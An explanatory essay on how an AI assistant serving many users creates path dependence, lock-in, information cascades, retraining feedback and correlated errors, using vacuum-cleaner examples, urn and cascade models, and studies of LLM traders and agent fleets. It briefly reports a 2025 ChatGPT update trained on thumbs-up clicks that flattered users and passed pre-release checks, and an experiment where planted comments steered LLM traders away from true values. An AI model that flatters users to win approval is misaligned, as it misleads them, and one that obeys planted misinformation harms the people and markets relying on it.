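# Path dependence and unpredictability when one AI system mediates many users

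## How one AI system links the choices of its users

A process is path dependent when early events, some of them accidental, change where it ends up. Economists and sociologists know this mostly from markets and fashions, where some people follow the choices they see others make, and a product that got lucky in its first month can still be ahead years later. An AI assistant can create path dependence on almost any question people ask it, because what early users do with their answers may change the answers later users get.

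A few AI assistants now have more than a billion users each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026) reported that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, had passed the same mark by July. These counts overlap, and some are weekly while others are monthly, so they can't be added together. If each ChatGPT user is a separate person, about one in seven people worldwide use it every week.

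Asking an AI assistant which cordless vacuum cleaner to buy is an ordinary request from someone who has never heard of any of the brands on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) includes "Find the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment" among its sample questions, and according to the company's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT can show products whenever a question suggests that the user wants to shop. If all 10,000 people in a town ask the same assistant to choose between three vacuum cleaners, A, B and C, what the town ends up owning depends a good deal on whether anything the earlier buyers did can influence the later ones.

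### A fixed model whose users never see each other

Suppose the developer finished training the model before release, the model looks nothing up, and no user sees another user's conversation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the answer varies between conversations. If the model names product A in 60% of conversations, B in 30% and C in 10%, and each of 10,000 users buys the product it names, A sells about 6,000 units, give or take 50 or so. In a second, identical town, A's market share will almost always be within two percentage points of its share in the first.

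Suppose also that A's battery dies after a year, leaving about 6,000 households with a dead battery. If the 10,000 households had each asked a different friend, some friends would have wrongly recommended A and others B or C, and the mistakes would partly have cancelled out. A shared error, meaning a mistake or leaning that reaches every user of one system at once, does not average out. A town of ten million would still have dead batteries in 60% of its households.

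A model can lean towards one answer without making a factual mistake. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written in 2025 when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default behaviour cannot suit every preference across so many cultures and contexts. For example, a vacuum cleaner that is right for a small flat may be a poor choice for a farmhouse, so a model that tends to assume users live in small flats will give the same poor advice to people in farmhouses everywhere.

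The fixed model lacks feedback, the process by which earlier users' choices change what later users see or are told. The last buyer's answer comes from the same 60/30/10 mix as the first buyer's. A tester can therefore forecast fairly easily what the town will own and what will go wrong with it, without observing a second town. Before release, the tester can ask the model the question a thousand times, record the mix, and take the three machines apart. The forecast mainly assumes that the townspeople phrase the question as the tester did and then follow the advice.

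### A system that draws on what earlier users did

Even when the model itself stays the same, it may look up sales rankings, star ratings, reviews and forum posts. This text changes from one buyer to the next, and earlier buyers wrote some of it.

As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 buyers in a town ask the same AI assistant which of three vacuum cleaners to buy. The assistant recommends the one with the most reviews and picks at random when there is a tie. Each buyer follows the advice and leaves one review. No product has any reviews at the start, so the first recommendation is random. The first buyer's review then puts that product ahead, and the assistant recommends it to everyone who follows. The whole town buys the same product because of one random pick. An identical town would have only a one-in-three chance of settling on the same one.

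If the tester had asked the assistant a thousand trial questions on release day, before any reviews existed, it would have named each of the three products about a third of the time. That result accurately describes the assistant on that day, and even the average over many towns. But it is useless as a forecast for any one town, because no town ends up anywhere near a three-way split.

Real assistants use nothing so crude, but they do use information from earlier buyers. PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked*, which draws on OpenAI's documentation, lists consumer reviews and ratings, prices and technical specifications among the information ChatGPT uses to choose products. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* reports that the shopping tool may give more weight to experiences shared on sites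 such as Reddit than to paid marketing or reviews on the product's own page, and that OpenAI has found it hard to teach the model which reviews are genuine. Popularity can also affect the choice directly. According to Search Engine Land, price takes priority when the user mentions a budget, while popularity or design may matter more when the user does not. Two people with the same need could therefore get answers that reflect different amounts of feedback from earlier buyers, just because one of them mentioned a budget.

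These descriptions establish that earlier buyers can influence later ones through the assistant, but not how strongly. Many reviewers never consulted an assistant, and when it draws on their reviews, it is only passing on opinions formed without it. Full feedback requires people who buy on the assistant's advice and then leave a review or other record that the assistant reads. With over a billion users, there must be some such people, though the sources give no count.

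Feedback can amplify a product's lucky start, but it can also correct a bad recommendation. In the town with the fixed model, 6,000 dead batteries did not affect the next answer. An assistant that reads reviews would find 6,000 angry ones and could stop recommending A. Which effect is stronger will depend on how quickly the product's quality becomes clear and how heavily the assistant weighs complaints against sales.

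### A system retrained on its users' reactions

Feedback can also change the model itself, because developers use people's reactions, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, to train the next version. If people in the town tend to approve of answers that name a brand they have already seen in a neighbour's kitchen, the next version will name that brand more often to everybody.

Researchers have studied this kind of loop under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that alters the thing it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps to cause the default. The bank's records then appear to confirm the rating, and the next model learns from those records. The review also describes a lender that ends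 up with data only on the loans it approved. The assistant's data can have a similar gap. It gets reactions to the vacuum cleaners it recommends and hardly any to the others, so if C is the best machine but the first version rarely recommended it, the reactions contain little evidence that could correct the mistake.

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones, in which people respond to a prediction by preventing the predicted outcome. In their example, a hospital gives extra follow-up care to patients whom a model rates as likely to be readmitted, and so keeps them out of hospital. In the town, the system might recommend A so heavily that shops run out and the queue at the repair desk grows, until users lose faith in the advice and the next version recommends A less. The review also relays an argument by the researcher Khritankov that the effects of a feedback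 loop may show only after a model has been in use for some time.

Feedback from some ChatGPT users helped to change how the model behaved for all users. In May 2025, OpenAI described an update that it had withdrawn because the model flattered and agreed with users too much. The update's training had included a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that these clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

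People in general seem to like agreement, so training on their clicks would probably have pushed the model towards flattery in any society that tried it. It would therefore be a stretch to call this path dependence. Feedback can make small accidents grow, but some feedback pushes in the same direction every time, which makes the result quite predictable, even when it is bad.

OpenAI also said that the assistant's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse. This feedback loop runs within one user's history, and it links users only when one user's history changes what another user gets.

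### Two identical towns

People copy one another with or without an assistant. A buyer recommends a vacuum cleaner to a sister, or an office orders the model that the manager has at home. So even if the AI model is fixed, people's influence on one another can move a town's choices in a direction that no tester of the model would have foreseen. A fixed model might actually reduce this drift. If it recommends product A to nearly everyone in every town, the towns will resemble each other more than if people had relied on gossip, but they will also share any problems with A. Once the assistant reads the web, copying outside the system becomes harder to distinguish from feedback inside it, because the assistant draws on what people have posted in forums.

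Each imaginary town is a world, meaning one isolated run of a population, with its own history that people in other runs cannot see. Comparing worlds shows whether accidents mattered. If two worlds start with the same options, starting point and kind of people but still end up different, the remaining variation between them is inherent unpredictability. With the fixed model, this was only a percentage point or two. Under the most-reviews rule, two worlds ended up with entirely different products two times out of three, and a forecaster could not have predicted which product would win in which town, however much they knew about the vacuum cleaners.

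Inherent unpredictability is the spread of outcomes that an observer sees across several worlds, whereas path dependence is the lasting influence of an early accident within one world. A process could be path dependent and still nearly predictable if early accidents shift the final market shares only slightly.

The two towns differ in an aggregate effect, which is a change in the outcome for a whole population, such as its market shares or spread of opinions, rather than for one user. Suppose now that A, B and C are equally good. Then every buyer under the most-reviews rule got sound advice and a decent machine, and a reader of all 10,000 conversations would find nothing wrong with any of them. Yet two of the three makers sold nothing, and if the winner's factory has a bad year, the whole town has the same problem at once. This hardly matters for vacuum cleaners, but it might matter a lot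 if users were asking which news source to trust or which software component to build on.

A real society's history happens only once, so researchers can't observe how else it might have gone. They have to create small experimental societies instead, as sociologists did when they divided the listeners in an online music market into separate populations.

### The usual tests before release

Pre-deployment testing means all the checks that a developer or an outside group makes on an AI system before general release. The usual ones are these:

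- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.
- In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to provoke the system into harmful or forbidden behaviour.
- A trial with individual users measures how people do on some task with the system's help, or how they rate its answers.
- In a small release, the developer gives the new version to a fraction of users first. Often this takes the form of an A/B test, which compares those users with others who still have the old version.

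Drawing on OpenAI's description, the newsletter Interconnects listed much the same tests for the 2025 ChatGPT update: benchmark-style evaluations, spot checks by experts, safety evaluations in high-risk areas, and A/B tests that tracked engagement and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. None of these tests evaluates the user population as a whole. Benchmarks and red-teaming examine single answers, and a user trial examines single people. A small release reaches many people at once, but the developer normally reads the result as an average over individual users.

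These checks can miss problems even within a single conversation. The evaluations run before that update did not catch the flattery, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in the A/B tests rated it well. A better benchmark could have caught the flattery, which is visible in a single conversation, but it could not catch an effect that appears only across many conversations.

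In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) accept that testing before release can find certain classes of failure, but argue that it cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social settings, partly because users change their behaviour in response to its outputs. They put effects across populations and institutions in a separate category, the large-scale impact audit, which takes place after deployment and often needs data over a long period. In this position paper, they argue from the general features of deployed systems and do not measure how much a test before release would miss.

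The assistant that recommends the product with the most reviews would probably pass every check on the list. Its benchmark answers are all acceptable, and the people in the user trial get a good vacuum cleaner. A red team might discover that fake reviews can steer it, which is useful to know but is a different fault. A small release might even reveal one product starting to pull ahead, but only in the town where the release took place. If the same release could turn out differently in two identical societies, it is unclear what a test before release can show.

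## Models in which early chance decides the outcome

Mathematicians and economists have several models in which populations that start out identical end up very different by chance. The simplest uses coloured balls instead of people.

### The Pólya urn

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. According to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007), the mathematician George Pólya used this scheme to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. It is also a crude model of a market in which each new buyer copies the choice of one earlier buyer, picked at random.

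The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each, so zero, one and two reds are equally likely.

This pattern holds for any number of draws. In n draws, each order with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n+1) for every k. After 100 draws, every count from 0 to 100 reds has a 1 in 101 chance.

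The share of red in each urn eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. The final shares in two urns therefore differ by a third on average. The unpredictability score, U, is this average difference, measured in market share between pairs of worlds and averaged over the options. It does not shrink with more draws, staying at about 33 percentage points after 100 draws and after 10,000. If each buyer tossed a fair coin instead of copying others, the difference would be about 5.6 points after 100 buyers and 0.6 after 10,000, and every population would end up evenly split.

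The early draws matter most. The first one moves the share of red from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, whereas the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. A red first draw gives red a 75% chance of holding the majority in the long run. Before the first draw, nobody can forecast the final share at all, but someone who has watched 100 draws can typically forecast it to within about five percentage points. All the urns start out identical, so their final shares differ because of the draws and not because of small differences at the start. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, also distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions.

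A small change to the rule removes the unpredictability, at least in theory. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour, the share of red always approaches one half, as Pemantle explains, but this can take a very long time. The first draw gives one colour more than 99% of the balls, and after a billion draws that colour would still have about 98% on average. The long-run result may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a population the size of the Earth's.

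### Products that improve with use

The urn model includes no reason for buyers to copy others. Arthur (1989) proposed one in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, where each technology improves as more people adopt it, for example because early users find faults and the maker fixes them.

An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes the mechanism using two competing technologies, A and B. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person's benefit from a technology is their natural liking for it plus a bonus for every person who has already adopted it.

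Suppose people value their favourite technology ten points above the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. As long as neither technology leads by more than ten adopters, everyone picks their favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one at random with each arrival. Once A leads by 11, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. This is called lock-in: an early lead sustains itself, even for an option people would not choose independently.

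With these numbers, lock-in takes 121 adopters on average. An observer who knows everyone's preferences and payoffs can predict that one technology will take over the market and can calculate the odds, but cannot predict which one. If technologies instead become less attractive with use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, Arthur finds that the market splits evenly and predictably.

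If people preferred their favourite by 100 points instead of ten, lock-in would take about 10,000 adopters on average. A trial with 1,000 users would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it. The trial would nearly always show two products sharing the market, even though the market would later lock in to one of them.

Lock-in of this kind is hard to undo because the leading technology keeps improving, so its advantage in payoffs soon exceeds any fixed subsidy for the other technology. Arthur also warns historians against assuming that the technology that won must have been superior. For example, the hands of a clock made in 1433 for Florence cathedral turn anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550 even though clockwise hands have no obvious advantage.

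### Information cascades

People may also follow others because they take popularity as evidence of quality. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can lead a whole population to make the wrong choice even when everyone reasons perfectly.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner is bad, but people start out thinking it is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint about it, perhaps from trying it in a shop, and the hint is right 70% of the time. People decide one after another whether to buy, and they can see what earlier people chose but not what their hints were.

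1. Ann's hint wrongly says that the machine is good, so she buys it.
2. Bob sees Ann buy and works out what her hint was. If his own hint says "good", he buys too. If it says "bad", the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that he buys.
3. Carol's hint says "bad". But Ann must have had a good hint and Bob probably had one, which together make it 75% likely that the machine is good. Carol's own hint lowers this to 57%. That is still more than half, so she buys.
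4. Dan learns nothing from Carol's purchase, because she would have bought the machine whatever her hint. He is in the same position as she was, so he buys too, and so does everyone after him.

From Carol onwards, people are in an information cascade: their best choice no longer depends on their own information. By the formula in the 1992 paper, if each person's hint is right 70% of the time, the population ends up in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time. Seeing earlier choices therefore raises people's accuracy only from 70% to 75%, although the first 100 hints, pooled together, would almost certainly give the right answer. In two worlds with the same bad machine, there is a 37% chance that nearly everyone buys it in one and nearly everyone rejects it in the other.

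Banerjee independently found the same kind of herding in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). In his model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which yields a reward. Choosing an option close to the right one earns nothing, so it makes sense to copy an earlier choice exactly.

Unlike Arthur's lock-in, a cascade is fragile, because everyone in it knows it is based on very little evidence. If a magazine published a negative test result that was no more accurate than one private hint, the next person whose own hint was also negative would refuse to buy, and people would start learning from each other's choices again.

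If people could see earlier buyers' hints as well as their purchases, they would eventually settle on the right choice. An AI assistant that passes on sales figures leaves its users in Carol's position. If it passes on what reviewers found when they used the machine, its users get something closer to the hints.

But better information can also make people's choices less accurate. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, considers a public announcement that is slightly more accurate than anyone's private hint. Everyone follows the announcement from the start, so their choices never reveal their own hints. If each hint is right 70% of the time and the announcement 71%, the population is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without the announcement. The same would presumably happen if everyone first consulted an assistant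 that was right 71% of the time and gave them all the same answer.

### When an early lead lasts

In each of these models, the next person's choice depends on what earlier people chose. Let p be the share of earlier people who chose option A, and f(p) the chance that the next person chooses it. If people ignore one another, f(p) is constant. In the Pólya urn, f(p) equals p. If everyone buys whichever of two products has more reviews, f(p) jumps from 0 to 1 as p passes one half.

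van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, uses this relationship as a test for lock-in. Suppose that A is the inferior option, in the sense that most people would choose B if they could not see what others chose. Then A can keep an early lead only if its share reaches a point where f(p) is at least p. If 80% of earlier people chose A but only 70% of new people do, A's share falls, the next people see a weaker majority, and the lead starts to unravel.

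In his example, only 15% of people would choose A unaided, but 95% of the early choosers happen to take it. The next group weighs its own taste against A's popularity and chooses A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the groups are the same size, A's overall share drops to 75%. A third group then chooses A 45% of the time, which lowers the share to 65%, and A loses its overall majority with the seventh group. This halfway rule is f(p) = (0.15 + p)/2, which equals p only at 15%, so every world ends up there. This is self-correction, the movement of popularity back toward what people would choose independently. It can be slow, because each new group is a smaller part of the total. It would take more than 300 groups for A's share to come within five points of 15%.

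With a different f, the same tastes and the same lucky start lead to lock-in. Suppose that one person in ten chooses alone, and that 15% of these people pick A. Each of the others asks three earlier choosers, picked at random, and goes with the majority. Then

f(p) = 0.015 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³).

The graph of this f is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It crosses the line f(p) = p at about 2%, 61% and 88%. Between 61% and 88%, f(p) is greater than p, so A's share grows. Above 88% it falls back to 88%, and below 61% it tends to fall to about 2%. If 95% of the early choosers pick A, its share settles at about 88%, even though 85% of people would have picked B on their own.

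The crossings at 2% and 88% are stable, while 61% is a tipping point. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) restates a general theorem that the share always converges to a stable crossing and has some chance of reaching each of them. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) states that, for smooth curves, f can be no steeper than the diagonal where the share settles. Identical worlds with this S-shaped f could therefore settle at shares 86 percentage points apart.

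The upper resting point disappears if two people in ten choose alone, instead of one in ten. Then f(p) stays below p everywhere above the lowest crossing, and A's share eventually settles at about 3% in every world. But if A had 95% of the first 100 choosers, nearly 300,000 people would have to choose before it lost its majority. For most of that time, an observer could hardly tell this slow self-correction from lock-in.

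### How an AI system changes the curve

An assistant that looks up what earlier buyers did becomes part of f. Suppose the assistant again recommends the product with the most reviews, now out of two, but only a fraction w of buyers follow its advice. The rest choose unaided, and 15% of them pick A. While A is ahead, the chance that the next buyer picks it is w + 0.15(1 − w), which is more than one half if w is above about 41%. If half of all buyers follow the assistant, A can stay ahead indefinitely with 57.5% of the market. If only a third do, A always loses an early lead.

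The assistant gives the same answers in both cases. Whether the market locks in depends on how many people follow its advice, which a test of the answers can't measure.

An assistant can also flatten the curve. If it relies on laboratory tests and ignores popularity, its advice doesn't change with p, and the more people follow it, the less the early buyers matter. If it gives more weight to complaints than to sales, f might even slope downwards for a bad product, because each additional buyer might complain.

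A system can steepen the curve without persuading anyone, simply by leaving options out. In one condition of an online experiment, van de Rijt let participants choose only among the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked A, the participant got A automatically. This happens with probability p², and a participant gets a real choice with probability 2p(1 − p). If g is the chance that someone with a real choice picks A, then

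f(p) = p² + 2p(1 − p)g, and so f(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2g − 1).

With this filter, f(p) is at least p whenever g is at least one half. In the experiment, the inferior option started with an artificial share of about 93%. To keep that share, A must win 93% of new choosers when everyone can see both options, but only half of those who have a choice when the filter applies. The inferior option locked in on two of seven questions with the filter, and on none when participants could see both options and how popular they were. Many AI assistants filter much more heavily than this when they name three products out of hundreds, though they may not filter by popularity.

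### Retraining and stable points

So far the system has responded to one choice at a time. Developers also retrain their models in rounds, and the theory of performative prediction studies the effects of this repeated retraining. A model is at a stable point if it is still the best fit to the data that result after people react to it. Retraining then produces the same model again.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose a video's quality is worth two minutes of watching and prominence adds half of the predicted time. If the first model predicts 10 minutes, people watch for 2 + 5 = 7. The retrained model predicts 7, people watch for 5.5, and the predictions keep falling towards 4. If the first prediction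 is 0, later predictions rise through 2, 3 and 3.5, also towards 4. The predictions approach 4 whatever the first model's error, and 4 is stable because a prediction of 4 minutes leads people to watch for 2 + 2 = 4.

In general, if quality is worth q minutes and prominence adds β times the prediction, the stable point is q/(1 − β). Retraining reaches it from any starting point if β is between −1 and 1. If β is 1, the prediction rises by q every round and there is no stable point. If β is 1.2, a difference of one minute between the first predictions in two worlds grows by 20% each round. β is negative in self-negating loops, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road draws enough drivers to jam it. If β is below −1, the forecasts overshoot by more each round.

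Earlier theorems, including those of Perdomo and colleagues (2020), guarantee convergence only when the model has a small influence on its data. Hardt shows that developers can also handle strong positive feedback by penalising large predictions during training. The predictions may then be inaccurate, but they still rank the videos by quality. He argues that retraining will eventually settle on ranking by quality, even if the display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for only 10%.

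This is the most reassuring result among these models, but it depends on three assumptions that an AI assistant may not meet. Part of the outcome must be independent of the model, whereas in Arthur's markets a product improves because people adopt it. Every item must keep getting some exposure, but products that an assistant never recommends may get none. The feedback in the proofs is essentially linear, so there is only one stable point. With an S-shaped response there could be several, and retraining might preserve whichever the early accidents favoured.

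Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model, the model's distance from human text shrinks by a tenth per round, leaving about half after six rounds. With no fresh human text, an idealised model never changes, so it keeps any peculiarities it started with.

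### Finding the curve for a real product

The results of these models are conditional. For example, if f crosses the diagonal at two stable points, worlds that start out identical can end up far apart. But a developer can't learn from a model which f a given product has. In the examples above, the outcome changed completely when the share of independent choosers went from 10% to 20%, or when the share of buyers who followed the assistant passed 41%.

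A developer can measure part of f before release by feeding the assistant made-up sales figures and reviews and recording how its recommendations change. The rest of f depends on how many people follow the advice and how they influence one another. The strength of retraining feedback, β, is also hard to know in advance, because the developer has to deploy the model and retrain it twice to calculate it. In the video example, successive predictions of 10, 7 and 5.5 change by 3 and then by 1.5, so β = 1.5/3 = 0.5 if conditions stay constant.

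Researchers also can't tell from a single market whether a product with 88% of sales is the one that 88% of people want, or one that 15% want and that got lucky early on. To find out, they need to see what people choose when they don't know what others chose, and what happens when the same market starts again from nothing.

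## Errors that every user of one system shares

Many users can also make the same mistake without the copying in the urn model, as in the town where a fixed assistant steered 6,000 households to the vacuum cleaner with the bad battery. Averaging across users removes less of such an error when their errors are more closely correlated.

### Why a million users can count as fifty

Suppose a million people each estimate how long a new vacuum cleaner will last, and a typical estimate is off by one year. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average of all the estimates is typically off by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours.

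Now suppose that they all consulted the same assistant first, so any two people's errors have a correlation of r. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error. The sum of N errors has a variance of Nσ² from the individual people, plus rσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

The second term shrinks as more users join, but the first does not. With r = 0.02 and N = 1,000,000, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.14 of one user's, compared with 0.001 if the errors were independent. The average estimate is typically off by about 52 days. The effective number of users is about 50, meaning that the average of that many independent people would be equally accurate. Going from a thousand users to a million only reduces the typical error from 0.145 years to 0.141.

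If the assistant's mistake accounted for 2% of the variance in people's errors and the rest was particular to each person, the correlation between two users' errors would be 0.02. Someone who compared a few users would not notice a correlation that small.

Running the town again would not reveal the mistake either, because a second town with the same fixed assistant makes the same 52-day error. A tester needs the true answer or a comparison group without the assistant to detect it.

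Switching to another company's assistant may remove less of the error than expected. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction.

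### Algorithmic monoculture

The idea that a better adviser can make a group worse off comes largely from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Earlier critics had compared this to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

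In the model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own interviewers' ranking of the applicants or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor, who sells the same list to both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

As a simplified example, suppose three people apply and only one is good. Each firm's interviewers rank the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time, and last 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time.

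- If both firms use their interviewers, the first firm finds the good applicant 60% of the time. If it fails, the second firm has a 70% chance, because one of the two bad applicants is already gone. Together they hire the good applicant 88% of the time.
- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list. The good applicant is among them 85% of the time.

Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm. If its rival uses interviewers, buying raises the firm's chance of getting the good applicant from 44% to 50.5%. If its rival uses the algorithm, buying raises it from 40.5% to 42.5%. So both firms buy, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance, down from 44%, because the second firm no longer benefits from a fresh opinion.

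The loss in this example is small. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best combination of advice sources would give. The bound holds for any number of firms and sources, provided, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate this condition without limit, the loss has no limit either. A strong bias shared by every source could therefore do much more damage than ordinary noise.

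### Risk across a fleet of agents

The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which take actions as well as give advice. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet of agents built on one underlying AI model. They divide each agent's harm into a part caused by its own independent mistakes and a part caused by a fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

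In one numerical example, independent mistakes cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per agent. There is also a 3% chance of a common fault that adds one unit per agent, so the expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. But a regulator may care more about the worst 5% of cases. In a very large fleet, the common fault is present in three-fifths of those cases, so their average harm per agent is 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.75. Adding agents does not lower this figure, whereas without the common fault it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

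The theorem assumes that the common fault affects the agents at once, that its average strength stays constant as the fleet grows, and that all the agents' other mistakes are independent. The conclusion follows quickly from these assumptions. The theorem does not establish whether real agents have such faults, or how often, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative.

If the agents in a fleet respond to one another, and each adds a fraction λ of the others' average harm to its own, the fleet's average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. If the agents share no fault and λ is constant, a large fleet has higher average harm but no extra risk in the worst cases.

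Another theorem covers agents that all run on different models but copy one another more under stress. Suppose λ, their tendency to copy, is 0.1 in calm periods and rises to 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. The average harm is about 0.17 in calm periods and 0.375 in stressful ones. The average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, however large the fleet. Although their models differ, the agents face the same stress at the same time, so they all copy more at once.

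Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption behind this second theorem a conjecture. They cite experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models followed their own private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for humans. Models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so λ depends partly on what the operator tells the agents. No experiment has tested whether λ rises under stress. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the evidence on herding is mixed, and nobody has tested whether herding or independent judgement dominates in live markets.

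### Language models as traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models 64 scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions, and averaged five answers per scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left.

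The leftover parts were correlated. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model, as averaging about two independent traders would. More capable models agreed more with one another, while coming from the same company made no clear difference. The link with capability is based on 21 pairs formed from only seven models, so it is less certain than if the pairs were independent. Agreement also does not necessarily mean shared error, because the leftover parts include responses to trends and analysts' opinions, some of which may be sensible.

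The researchers next simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of a single language model that received a noisy estimate of the true value. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the language models' share of the market grew.

In another version, every language model also read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The price now moved further from the true value as the language models' share of the market grew. When they made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

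This experiment shows how much harm shared misinformation can do, but the set-up was severe. The comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the effect may be obedience. The agents were also compared with random traders, who can't be misled because they ignore all information. A market of people who had read the same comments would have been a more informative comparison, but the experiment did not include one.

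Language models do not always produce good prices, even without misinformation. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, prices approached the competitive level less well in markets of language models than in human markets. The results differed greatly between model families.

### Remedies in a simulation of wealth advice

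If shared models cause shared errors, an obvious remedy is to use more models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in a simulation of clients whose AI agents manage their investments. In the simulation, one provider served 80.5% of clients, in line with a measured share of chatbot use, and the correlation between providers was taken from the experiment by Ross and colleagues.

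Kohli's version of the correlated-error formula gives an effective number of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over an unlimited number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the outputs of different providers' models are also correlated.

The market-wide falls in the simulation came from automatic rules, not from the agents' shared opinions. Many agents applied the same rules to sell when prices became volatile or a client's losses passed 15%, and they applied them to the same market data on the same day. Shared opinions mostly move money between companies, because an agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it.

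Kohli measured the five-day market fall, caused by the agents' own trading, that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. The remedies changed it as follows:

| Remedy | Change in the extreme fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% (no clear effect) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' total trading on days when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
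| Giving clients' selling rules different settings | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. Having more providers did help when false information reached only one of them. It pushed the market down by 1.05% when it reached only the dominant provider, and by 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When the same false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether one provider was dominant or all ten were equal.

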